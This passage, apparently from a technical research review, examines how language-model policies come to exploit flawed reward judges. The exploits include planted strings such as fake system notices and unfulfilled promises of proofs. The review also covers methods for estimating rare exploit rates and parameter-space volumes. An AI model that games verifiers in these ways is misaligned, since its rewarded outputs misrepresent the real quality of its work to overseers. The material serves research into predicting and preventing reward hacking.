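The string with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Predictions from acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in four of them, and predictions from propensity alone in the other two. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64, or one time in eight if we count each pair of strings as a single test. Lyu and colleagues also tested only clear cases, training from checkpoints where the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest.

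The timing predictions were much less precise. For the "advanced algorithms" claim in the table, the predicted onset was step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. All six onsets fell inside their windows, but all came earlier than the central prediction.

The first string to reach onset was sometimes replaced later. In three of the four runs where the losing string had the higher acceptance rate, that string reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the winner and had replaced it by step 300. The average advantage explains this too. Once "{" fills most rollouts, the judge accepts about 69% of each group, so only a string with a higher acceptance rate, such as "Thought process:" at 86%, can still gain, and only if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the promise of a proof had vanished from the rollouts by then, and the original winner kept its place. A sweep that stops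 soon after the first onset could therefore find different exploits from one that continues.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with one string blocked by a rule. The string with the highest remaining exposure won three of them. Two of those three were easy to predict because the blocked string had not won the original run, and the earlier winner won again. The other two runs are more informative because they blocked the original winner, and highest remaining exposure correctly predicted the new winner in only one of them.

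In the run where exposure made the wrong prediction, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but the "advanced algorithms" claim, which ranked third, won. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems and the starting policy's answers in general 26% of the time, so the notice had almost no average advantage. The alternative score, which accounts for this advantage, also ranked the wrong exploit first, the promise of a proof. That exploit's exposure was 2.15 and the winner's was 2.04, a difference that chance could easily reverse.

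Blocking the string that each run had originally exploited first delayed the first onset by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. With so many strings planted, each run was already close to exploiting another.

### Reach without a measurement of volume

These results fit the funnel hypothesis well, but Lyu and colleagues didn't measure parameter volume, so the strings with high exposure may also have occupied larger regions of parameter space.

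The policy started from the same weights when it trained against R1-Distill-Verifier and when it trained against the model that verifier came from. The share of nearby weight settings that would make the policy write "{" was therefore identical, but the outcomes differed. The volume of a behavior, measured without regard to the judge, can't explain that difference. The volume of *high-reward* policies might, because it depends on which strings the judge accepts. To separate the effect of volume from that of exposure, an experimenter could find strings with equal exposure, estimate how many small random changes to the weights make each one common, and test whether the strings with more such changes reach onset sooner.

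The evidence comes from one small policy, 300-step runs and short strings unrelated to the mathematics. The main runs with planted strings had only three starting checkpoints. An exploit that takes several actions, such as finding a file and then copying from it, may not behave like a string that the policy can write in a single action. In the runs with the four main judges, none of the 112 combinations of run and string reached onset at the lowest dose, compared with two of 112 at the middle dose and seven of 112 at the highest. The trend is in the expected direction, but the planned test did not quite settle whether dose has an effect ($p = 0.056$). Only four families reached onset in those runs, so the test could not have given a $p$-value below 0.017.

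### Estimating propensities too rare to observe

Planting strings made their propensities easy to measure. An exploit that nobody planted may have a propensity too low to observe directly. An experimenter needs about 300,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an exploit with a propensity of 1 in 100,000. Yet a 300-step training run with 256 rollouts per step would have a better than even chance of sampling that exploit at least once.

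*Importance sampling* estimates how often a rare behavior occurs by drawing samples from a different distribution, in which the behavior is common, and then correcting for the difference. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used it to estimate how often random inputs make a small model output a given token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling did better than ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. EleutherAI applied the idea to reward exploits by changing how the model starts its reasoning.

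Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model under study begins its reasoning with the words $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that a substitute model does. The experimenter draws $m$ beginnings $y_1,\dots,y_m$ from the substitute, lets the original model continue from each, and records $E_i = 1$ if the result is an exploit and 0 if not. For one problem, the estimated propensity is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

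Suppose the substitute produces beginnings 10,000 times as often as the original model would, and 20% of them lead to exploits. The estimate is then $0.2/10{,}000$, or 1 in 50,000, and a few dozen samples are enough to get it.

A useful substitute must produce openings that lead to exploits but that the original model might plausibly have written. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the original model, GPT-OSS-20B, on coding problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When this copy then reasoned before answering, the first five words of its reasoning led the original model to exploit 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude, a model from another company, led to exploits 0.5% of the time, and the original model was far less likely to have written them than the copy's.

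EleutherAI checked the estimates against direct sampling while training the original model on a separate set of exploits. Early in training, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The estimates were also erratic, falling by a factor of 1,000 between the second and third checkpoints although the measured rate rose. They came close to the measured rates only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and at some later checkpoints they exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

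The estimates were nearly always too low, even though the formula is correct on average. For example, suppose a model exploits by accident in 1 in 1,000 rollouts and on purpose in 1 in a million. The substitute almost always produces deliberate reasoning and follows the accidental route only once in 100,000 samples. In 99 out of 100 experiments with 1,000 samples each, the accidental route never appears and the estimate is about 1 in a million. In the remaining experiment, one accidental exploit appears with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 1 in 10. The average over many experiments is right, but a single experiment will almost certainly be too low by a factor of about 1,000. Something similar probably happened here, since the early exploits that EleutherAI examined mostly came without any reasoning about cheating, whereas the substitute's reasoning was usually about cheating from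 the start.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. In EleutherAI's easy prediction task, the slopes of these estimates over the first few checkpoints ranked all six cases in which an exploit later became common above all ten in which it didn't. However, only two of those ten came from the model trained on exploits.

EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning because it was cheaper, gave smoother learning curves and avoided technical problems with reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS. In supervised fine-tuning, every example of an exploit strengthens the behavior whether or not the model would have produced it, while in reinforcement learning the model must first sample the exploit and receive a reward. The perfect ranking therefore doesn't show whether the slopes would predict exploits that a model learns through sampling and reward.

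A newer method may give better estimates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with two checkpoints, $M$ and $N$, where fine-tuning has made a failure rarer in $N$. They exaggerate the difference between the two at each token $u$:

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

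Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives model $M$ and $\alpha = -1$ gives model $N$, while larger values make the failure more common than in either. Reichherzer and colleagues count failures at one large value of $\alpha$, measure the slope of the log failure rate there, and extrapolate linearly back to the real models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled rollouts. For longer programs, where failures took several forms, extrapolation avoided some large errors that occurred with importance sampling. Applying the method to reward exploits would require two checkpoints that differ in how often they exploit. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on insecure code rather than on exploits found in training.

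Rare exploits may also be concentrated in a few prompts. An average propensity of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one prompt in 1,000 leads to exploits 1% of the time and the rest never do. A sample of 250 problems, the number Lyu and colleagues used to measure propensity at each level of difficulty, would contain no such prompt 78% of the time, while their training set of 2,229 problems would contain about two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt in a large set will be by fitting a curve to the ten worst in a small one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, their estimates for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The same method could help an experimenter decide whether a sample of prompts is large enough to rule out an exploit, although a forecast based on ten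 prompts depends heavily on which prompts were sampled.

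## Measuring exploit volume in fully enumerable toy environments

The exposure experiments did not measure parameter volume, partly because nobody can list everything a language model might write. In a small environment with only a few observations and actions, an experimenter can list every way a policy could behave, calculate the exact reward for each, and measure how much of parameter space produces that behavior. The experimenter can then train many networks and check whether they end up exploiting as often as expected from those volumes.

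### Boolean functions as the source of the method

The method comes from research on why neural networks generalize to unseen data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible lists. The paper sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

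Some functions kept recurring across the 10 billion draws. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, which is 1.1% for the most common. All the frequent functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their lists of answers. If the formula holds for all functions, their volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude.

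Valle Pérez and colleagues then tested whether training favours functions with a large volume. They trained the network on 118 of the 128 input combinations, which left 1,024 functions that fit the training data. If training chose at random among all the weight settings that fit the data $S$, it would reach a function $f$ that fits with probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the function's volume and $P(S)$ is the total volume of the functions that fit. Over many runs, the frequencies were close to this prediction, with some scatter. For this comparison, they calculated the volumes from a mathematical approximation to a very wide network, and the match was much worse when they assumed a narrower distribution of weights. They also had to use modified training methods because ordinary stochastic gradient descent didn't fit all the data. The experiment supports a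 link between volume and training outcomes, but someone who had to choose the weight distribution in advance might have predicted the outcomes less well.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, deliberately changed the volumes by raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer network with a different activation function. This made complicated functions far more common. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 combinations. Networks that started from the wider distribution learned more complicated functions and made more errors on simple targets. A prediction based only on the volumes and the fit to the data matched the complexity of the trained functions well.

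These results are about supervised learning, and even there, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that the agreement between random sampling and gradient training depends on the amount of data. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because the policy generates its own training data, which change as it learns. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on network design for reinforcement learning, gives this as a reason for measuring a network's preference for simple functions before rather than after training.

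### Adapting the method to exploits

For reward exploits, observations take the place of the inputs, actions take the place of the output, and a reward replaces the correct answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make the observations and actions finite, and list every deterministic policy, meaning every rule that always takes the same action on the same observation. With $S$ observations and $A$ actions, there are $A^S$ of them.
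2. Calculate each policy's exact proxy and true reward from the probability that it visits each state.
3. Label a policy honest if both rewards are high, exploiting if only the proxy reward is high, and failing if the proxy reward is low.
4. Draw random parameters many times, round each network to its likelier actions and look up the label. The share of draws with each label estimates its volume.
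5. Train many networks, starting each from a new random draw, and compare the share of successful runs that exploit with $V_E/(V_E + V_H)$, where $V_E$ and $V_H$ are the exploiting and honest volumes.

The number of policies grows quickly with the number of observations and actions. Six observations and three actions give 729 policies, while 16 observations and four actions give 4.3 billion. For larger environments, the experimenter can label only the policies that the random draws produce.

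Sampling can measure the volume of common behaviours with relatively few draws. With 10,000 draws, the estimate of a 16.7% volume has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. But an exploit that takes up one millionth of parameter space needs three million draws for a 95% chance of appearing even once.

Exact rewards help distinguish an exploit from a training failure that looks the same. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a gridworld, a small map of squares, with pits that the agent should avoid. When a pit gave a reward of +5, trained agents walked into it, and the researchers at first took this for reward hacking. But an exact calculation showed that walking into the pit is the best policy only if the reward is more than about 7.8, so these agents were undertrained, which counts as failing under the labels above. When the reward was +20, walking into the pit was the best policy,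 and agents from all ten seeds learned it, so the same behaviour counted as exploiting.

It also helps to check that honest and exploiting policies can earn about the same proxy reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compared two handwritten policies before any training, one that hides the dirt it is standing on and one that carries dirt to a bin. Over 20 random layouts, the hiding policy earned a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the carrying policy earned 23.9 and 3.6.

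Rounding to deterministic policies can hide a conflict between the two rewards. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1. Both rewards rank the actions in the same order, so no switch between deterministic policies raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. But a policy that takes the third action 49% of the time and the first action otherwise earns a proxy reward of 0.98 and a true reward of 0.49. Switching to the second action every time raises the proxy reward to 1 and cuts the true reward to 0.1.

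This reflects a general result from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and corrects. Under a mild condition, any finite set of policies has a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and cannot be hacked. Once the set includes a continuous range of policies, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Calculating the rewards of the unrounded networks too is therefore worthwhile, and it takes little extra work in a finite environment.

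### A policy with two weights

The smallest useful example has two observations, two actions and four deterministic policies. The policy has two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, each drawn from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Each observation $i$ has a feature vector $f_i$ of length 1, and the angle between the two vectors is $\theta$. The policy takes action 1 on observation $i$ with probability

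$$p_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}(w \cdot f_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot f_i}},$$

and action 0 otherwise. A rollout consists of one action on each observation. Acting only on the first observation is the exploit and pays 1, while acting on both is honest and pays 0.8.

| Actions | Label | Proxy reward | Share of parameter space | Share at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | Exploiting | 1 | $\theta/360°$ | 16.7% |
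| (1,1) | Honest | 0.8 | $(180° - \theta)/360°$ | 33.3% |
| (0,1) | Failing | 0 | $\theta/360°$ | 16.7% |
| (0,0) | Failing | 0 | $(180° - \theta)/360°$ | 33.3% |

Action 1 is more likely on observation $i$ when $w \cdot f_i > 0$, so the rounded policy depends only on the direction of $w$. The directions with $w \cdot f_1 > 0$ and $w \cdot f_2 < 0$ form a wedge with angle $\theta$. Because the Gaussian makes all directions equally likely, the wedge's share of parameter space is $\theta/360°$.

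The spread of the Gaussian doesn't affect these shares, because multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the direction unchanged. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* about a single-layer network without a bias term, which has the same form as this policy. The spread would matter if we counted only policies that exploit in at least half of their rollouts. With very small weights, the action on each observation is close to a coin toss, and almost no policy would qualify. As the weights grow, the share that qualifies would approach 16.7%.

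### The first step and the fiftieth

Let $h$ be the reward for honest work. The expected proxy reward is

$$J(w) = p_1(1-p_2) + h\,p_1p_2 = p_1\left[1 - (1-h)p_2\right],$$

and its gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest, is

$$\nabla J = p_1(1-p_1)\left[1-(1-h)p_2\right]f_1 - (1-h)\,p_1p_2(1-p_2)\,f_2.$$

Suppose training starts from $w = 0$, where both probabilities are one half. The first exact gradient step is then proportional to

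$$\frac{1+h}{8}\,f_1 - \frac{1-h}{8}\,f_2.$$

For $h = 0.8$, the step is $0.225f_1 - 0.025f_2$. At 60°, $f_1 \cdot f_2 = 0.5$, so after the step $w \cdot f_2$ is proportional to $0.225 \times 0.5 - 0.025 = 0.0875$. Since $w \cdot f_1$ is also positive, the policy is in the honest region. If the reward for honest work is only 0.2, the step is $0.15f_1 - 0.1f_2$. Then $w \cdot f_2$ is proportional to $0.15 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = -0.025$, and the policy ends up in the exploiting region.

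The exploit's volume is 16.7% in both cases. Its exposure is also the same, because the starting policy exploits in 25% of rollouts and the scorer always rewards it. The cases differ in how much reward the policy gains by withholding the second action. Acting on the first observation is always rewarded, and because the two observations have similar features, learning to act on the first also makes action on the second more likely. At the start, only a large gain from withholding can outweigh this effect. In general, the first step leads to the honest region when $h > \tan^2(\theta/2)$, a threshold that equals one third at $\theta = 60°$.

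More training can reverse the outcome for $h = 0.8$. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of action 1 on the second observation rises to about 65% by step 17. By then, the policy takes action 1 on the first observation about 90% of the time and has little left to gain there, so the incentive to withhold the second action dominates. The probability falls below one half at around step 50, after which the rounded policy exploits. An experimenter would therefore record an honest policy at step 40 but an exploit at step 60.

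All runs from $w = 0$ with exact gradients are identical, so comparing frequencies requires random starting weights. If honest work also earns a reward of 1, then $J = p_1$ and the gradient always points along $f_1$. When the angle between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 60°, each step along $f_1$ also raises $w \cdot f_2$, so every run becomes honest if it continues long enough. However, the volumes predict that $16.7/(16.7 + 33.3)$, or one third, of the successful runs will exploit.

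*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition for the growth of an exploit that earns the same reward as honest work. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, exploiting and rejected rollouts, and let $q$ be the share of rewarded rollouts that exploit. Under exact gradient training, $q$ grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

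The first term is positive if learning to do correct work instead of failing also pushes the policy towards the exploit. The second is the exploit's own contribution to the reward, and is larger when exploits are already common. In the two-weight example at $w = 0$, the terms are $-(\cos\theta + \tfrac12)$ and $\tfrac12$, which add up to $-\cos\theta$. The exploit's share therefore falls if $\theta$ is below 90° and grows if it is above 90°, and the condition doesn't include volume.

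In the paper's small simulations, how correctness changed during training depended on the share of rewarded answers that were exploits at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The volumes also depend on which behaviour is the exploit. If we swapped the labels in the example so that acting on both observations was the exploit, the exploit's volume would be 33.3% instead of 16.7%. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a related result for their single-layer network. With seven inputs, the one function that always outputs 0 has a volume of 1/128, and the seven functions that output 1 for exactly one input combination have that same volume in total. Policies that behave the same way everywhere tend to have large volumes. Using a fake test that works for every programming problem is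 one such policy, while an exploit that works only in certain situations is more like the original (1,0) policy. This is a reason to expect some exploits to have large volumes, although a large language model may not represent them so simply.

### How much of the procedure researchers have tried

No published study appears to have carried out the full procedure for reward exploits, but several have completed parts of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) came close to completing the first three steps in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. To test a method for correcting flawed rewards, they generated three random environments with six states, three actions and episodes of four steps. For each one, they listed all 729 deterministic policies, calculated their rewards exactly, and made a flawed proxy by adding a bonus to three combinations of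 state and action. The policies that scored best on the three proxies ranked only at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles for true reward. They did not use a neural network to produce the policies, so there was no parameter volume to measure.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did the sampling step for five standard control tasks in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They drew 10,000 random networks for each of several small designs and ran each network for 20 episodes. In CartPole, where the policy must balance a pole on a cart, over 3% of the simplest networks solved the task without any training. Networks without bias terms generally did better, so the volume estimate and the training runs should use exactly the same network design. They did not label exploits, and they left open how well their results predict what learning algorithms achieve.

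*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained policies on flawed proxies in many random environments and gridworlds, and found that past some point, more optimization often lowered the true reward. It varied the environments and rewards, not the parameters, so it gives evidence of how common the problem is across tasks but doesn't measure how much of a network's parameter space produces policies that exploit the proxy.

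Combining these pieces would take little computing time. An experimenter could use a small network in one of the 729-policy environments, draw a million random settings of its weights, and train it a few thousand times. Repeating this for a few hundred of these random environments would show how often the volume ratio predicts the share of runs that exploit. Calculating rewards this way also gives each policy's exact regret (its shortfall from the best possible return), which is useful for estimating the local learning coefficient in a gridworld.

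### What a finite environment leaves out

The biggest omission is pretraining, since a language model doesn't start reinforcement learning from random weights. The two-weight example also makes discovery too easy, because all four behaviours begin at 25%. To imitate a pretrained honest policy, we could start with both action probabilities at 99.3%. The exploit would then appear in only 0.7% of rollouts, while its volume in the original distribution would still be 16.7%. Such a test should use sampled rollouts instead of exact gradients, since an exact gradient includes behaviours that a real training run might never sample.

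A language model has far too many possible behaviours to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of just 20 tokens. Pretraining determines which prompts the model treats as similar, and so how far an exploit learned on one problem spreads to others. The angle $\theta$ is a very crude substitute for these similarities, which differ from one pair of prompts to another and change during training.

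Some designs keep a pretrained model but limit what it can do. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* trained a language model with half a billion parameters to play a word-guessing game with only 156 allowed words. Because the list is closed, an experimenter can calculate the exact probability of every guess in a given position, and therefore the model's propensity for any exploit that consists of a single guess. Listing every guess is still far from listing every policy, and the study used only one seed.

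Software that checks only for exploits the designer added in advance, as in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), can miss exploits the designer didn't think of. Full enumeration can reveal them because it labels policies by their rewards, but it covers only the observations and actions that the designer included. For example, a finite version of the LeetCode environment whose only actions were different solutions to the problem would contain no policy that replaces run_tests(), and its measured exploit volume could be zero.

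## Comparing trained outcomes with randomly drawn parameters

Comparing volumes with training outcomes in a toy environment is a test of the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that training ends in each kind of behaviour about as often as random parameters that fit the data show it. The test doesn't require a list of every behaviour, so researchers can also apply it to larger networks. For reward exploits, the hypothesis equates two probabilities:

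$$\Pr_{\text{training}}\left[\text{exploit} \mid J \ge J_0\right] \approx \Pr_{\theta\sim\mu}\left[\,p(\theta)\ge c \mid J(\theta)\ge J_0\right].$$

A seed sweep can estimate the left side, the share of exploiting runs among those that reach a proxy reward of $J_0$. The right side is the same share among randomly drawn parameters that reach $J_0$.

If every run starts from new random weights, the reach rate is also a kind of volume, because it is the share of starting points from which training leads to the exploit. Under the hypothesis, this share is about equal to the share of possible end points that have the exploit. The two shares would differ for an exploit that occupies a tiny region but that training reaches even from distant starting points.

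### A million networks trained on handwritten digits

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the hypothesis in supervised learning. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, using 10,000 training images. Each run started from new random weights and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images, for which there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible lists of answers. They repeated this a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of examples.

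The comparison required the answers of random networks that fit the training data. Drawing such networks directly was infeasible because almost no random network classifies 10,000 images correctly. The study instead took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider. Exact formulas give this distribution when it is conditioned on a set of training examples.

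The two samples had 913 lists in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of lists made up 90% of each sample. A list's frequencies in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten. On average, the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images and the random ones 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement when they used pictures of clothing, film reviews and several other optimizers.

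Random draws predicted the results of SGD better than samples from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical idealization of gradient descent in very wide networks with very small steps. The lists produced from the kernel accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, which shows that close agreement with SGD was not guaranteed.

But the trained networks in this experiment were all very similar. Their error rates were below 2%, so most of their lists differed on only a few images, whereas an exploit and an honest solution differ much more. An error of a factor of ten would also be serious when predicting exploits. If honest and exploiting policies had equal volumes, the hypothesis would predict that half of successful runs exploit, but if those odds could be off by a factor of ten, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

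### Guess and check, and the objections to it

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew uniformly random parameters until a network classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, this guess-and-check method and other methods that don't use gradients reached about the same test accuracy as SGD.

The method is practical only for small training sets. If a random network has an even chance of getting each yes-or-no example right, about one draw in 1,000 fits ten examples, but only one in $10^{30}$ fits 100. (Real networks do better on simple patterns, but the cost still rises steeply.)

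*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) disputed the result. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the dispute. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in the original protocol, and in their own experiments guess-and-check generalized worse than gradient descent. Widening the networks improved results for gradient descent but not for guess-and-check. If the architecture alone explained generalization, widening should have affected both methods the same way, so at least some of the benefit of width seems to come from gradient descent.

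Alexander and colleagues then proved that such a gap exists in a simpler problem, reconstructing a matrix with a simple structure (low rank) from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. The "network" is a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check gets worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent does well on this problem. Adding more layers instead improves guess-and-check until its reconstruction is perfect. They proved the depth result only for linear networks with a normalized Gaussian distribution of weights.

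The linear case gives some intuition. Each entry in the product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent noise, and measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. A product of many random matrices, however, tends to have one dominant pattern, which a few measurements can identify.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a small network with width $w$ and depth $d$ closely reproduces the true answers. If we draw a larger network, with width $W$ and depth $D$, uniformly from all those that fit $n$ training examples, its error rate on new inputs is at most about

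$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof works because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, so large networks that behave like it take up most of the volume of those that fit the data. The bound still gets worse as $W$ grows, so it doesn't contradict the result about wide matrices.

This adds some support to the idea that simple exploits have large volumes. However, the theorem assumes that one rule produced all the training answers, so it doesn't directly compare two rules that earn the same reward.

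### Measuring outwards from a trained network

Drawing parameters at random would never find a working language model, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate how much of the parameter space around it gives nearly the same behaviour. They doubt the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, in which the chance that training ends at each point depends only on the starting distribution and the loss. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending somewhere in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, even if training favours some points within it.

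Their estimator works as follows:

1. Take a trained network $\theta^*$ with $n$ parameters and choose how much its outputs may change. Scherlis and Belrose used a limit of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over sample inputs.
2. Pick a random direction $u$ in parameter space and use a binary search to find the distance $r(u)$ at which the change in outputs reaches the limit.
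3. Repeat this for many directions and average $r(u)^n$.
4. Convert the average to a volume,

$$V = \frac{A_n}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^n\right],$$

where $A_n$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. With two parameters, $A_2 = 2\pi$ and the formula gives the average of $\pi r^2$, the area of a circle.

To get the probability of drawing a network in this region, they weight each point by the density $\rho$ of the distribution that sets the weights before training:

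$$\Pr = A_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[\int_0^{r(u)} \rho(\theta^* + su)\,s^{n-1}\,ds\right].$$

This method gave the figure of 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M, using 20 text passages to measure the change in outputs.

The main source of error is raising the distance the region extends in each direction to the $n$-th power. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further adds about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much to the estimate. The longest sampled direction therefore determines almost the entire estimate, and the directions that contribute most to the true volume are too rare to sample. The basic formula is correct on average, but a single estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too low.

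Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for it with importance sampling. They identify these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps. This clearly raised their estimates, which is nearly always an improvement because an estimate that is correct on average can exceed ten times the true volume at most 10% of the time. It remains unclear how far the improved estimates are from the true volume.

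The method also counts only the networks that a straight line from $\theta^*$ can reach without crossing the limit, so it leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere, such as those with the same neurons in a different order. For Pythia, the volume grew roughly as the limit to the power $n/2$, so a tenfold change in the limit changes the estimated volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude. Comparisons between networks therefore need to use the same limit. They should also include the estimates without the correction, in case the correction biases the comparison.

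One of their experiments resembles a comparison between an honest solution and an exploit. They trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one normally and the other with an added incentive to do badly on a separate "poison" set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, which is consistent with the hypothesis that networks that generalize badly have smaller volumes. But it had the larger volume for much of training, until around step 30,000. An experimenter who compared the networks only at a single early checkpoint would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

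The estimator is far too imprecise to predict a reach rate in a language model. For Pythia, an error of 0.001% in the exponent changes the estimated volume by 3,600 orders of magnitude. If the volumes of an exploiting and an honest network differed by even ten orders of magnitude, training would, under the hypothesis, almost always end in the larger one. The estimate also covers only networks that behave almost exactly like $\theta^*$, whereas the volume of an exploit includes every network that exploits, however it behaves otherwise.

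### Random changes to pretrained weights

For fine-tuning, the more relevant distribution is the one that Gan and Isola used, centred on the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. They define the *solution density* as the probability that a random perturbation raises the score $s$ on a task by at least $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta_0+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta_0) + m\right].$$

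One experiment used 500 perturbed copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with $\sigma = 0.001$. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On the Countdown number puzzle, it rose from 8% to 60%.

These shares are hard to interpret because they correspond to $m = 0$. Even if noise had no real effect on a model, its perturbed copies would match or beat the original about half the time because of random variation in the scores. Part of the rise could therefore mean only that larger models tolerate noise better. The density of copies that gained at least 5% also rose steadily with model size, which is better evidence that larger models have more improvements nearby.

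Gan and Isola also used the finding to build a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 perturbed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 examples, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. In one case, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%.

On GSM8K, RandOpt corrected Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers to 12.3% of the problems. On another 19.0%, the model had already found the right number and RandOpt improved only the format of its answer, so the measured gain depends partly on the scorer's format rules. This problem would be worse in a study of exploits, because a perturbation can raise the proxy reward without improving the work at all.

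The RandOpt code gave the same noise to all weight matrices of the same shape, so the draws were not fully independent. On Countdown, RandOpt scored 54.0% with shared noise and 55.6% with independent noise, so the sharing probably had little effect on the reported results. A new density study should still use independent noise, because shared noise changes the distribution whose volume the study measures.

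### Random changes that leave the weights alone

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. They left the model's weights unchanged and perturbed only its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. Each ensemble member had its own random set of token preferences, which stayed the same across all problems and every step of an answer. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

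On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of weight perturbations raised it to 74.7%. Under the original protocol with 5,000 draws, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each did significantly better on three of the other six.

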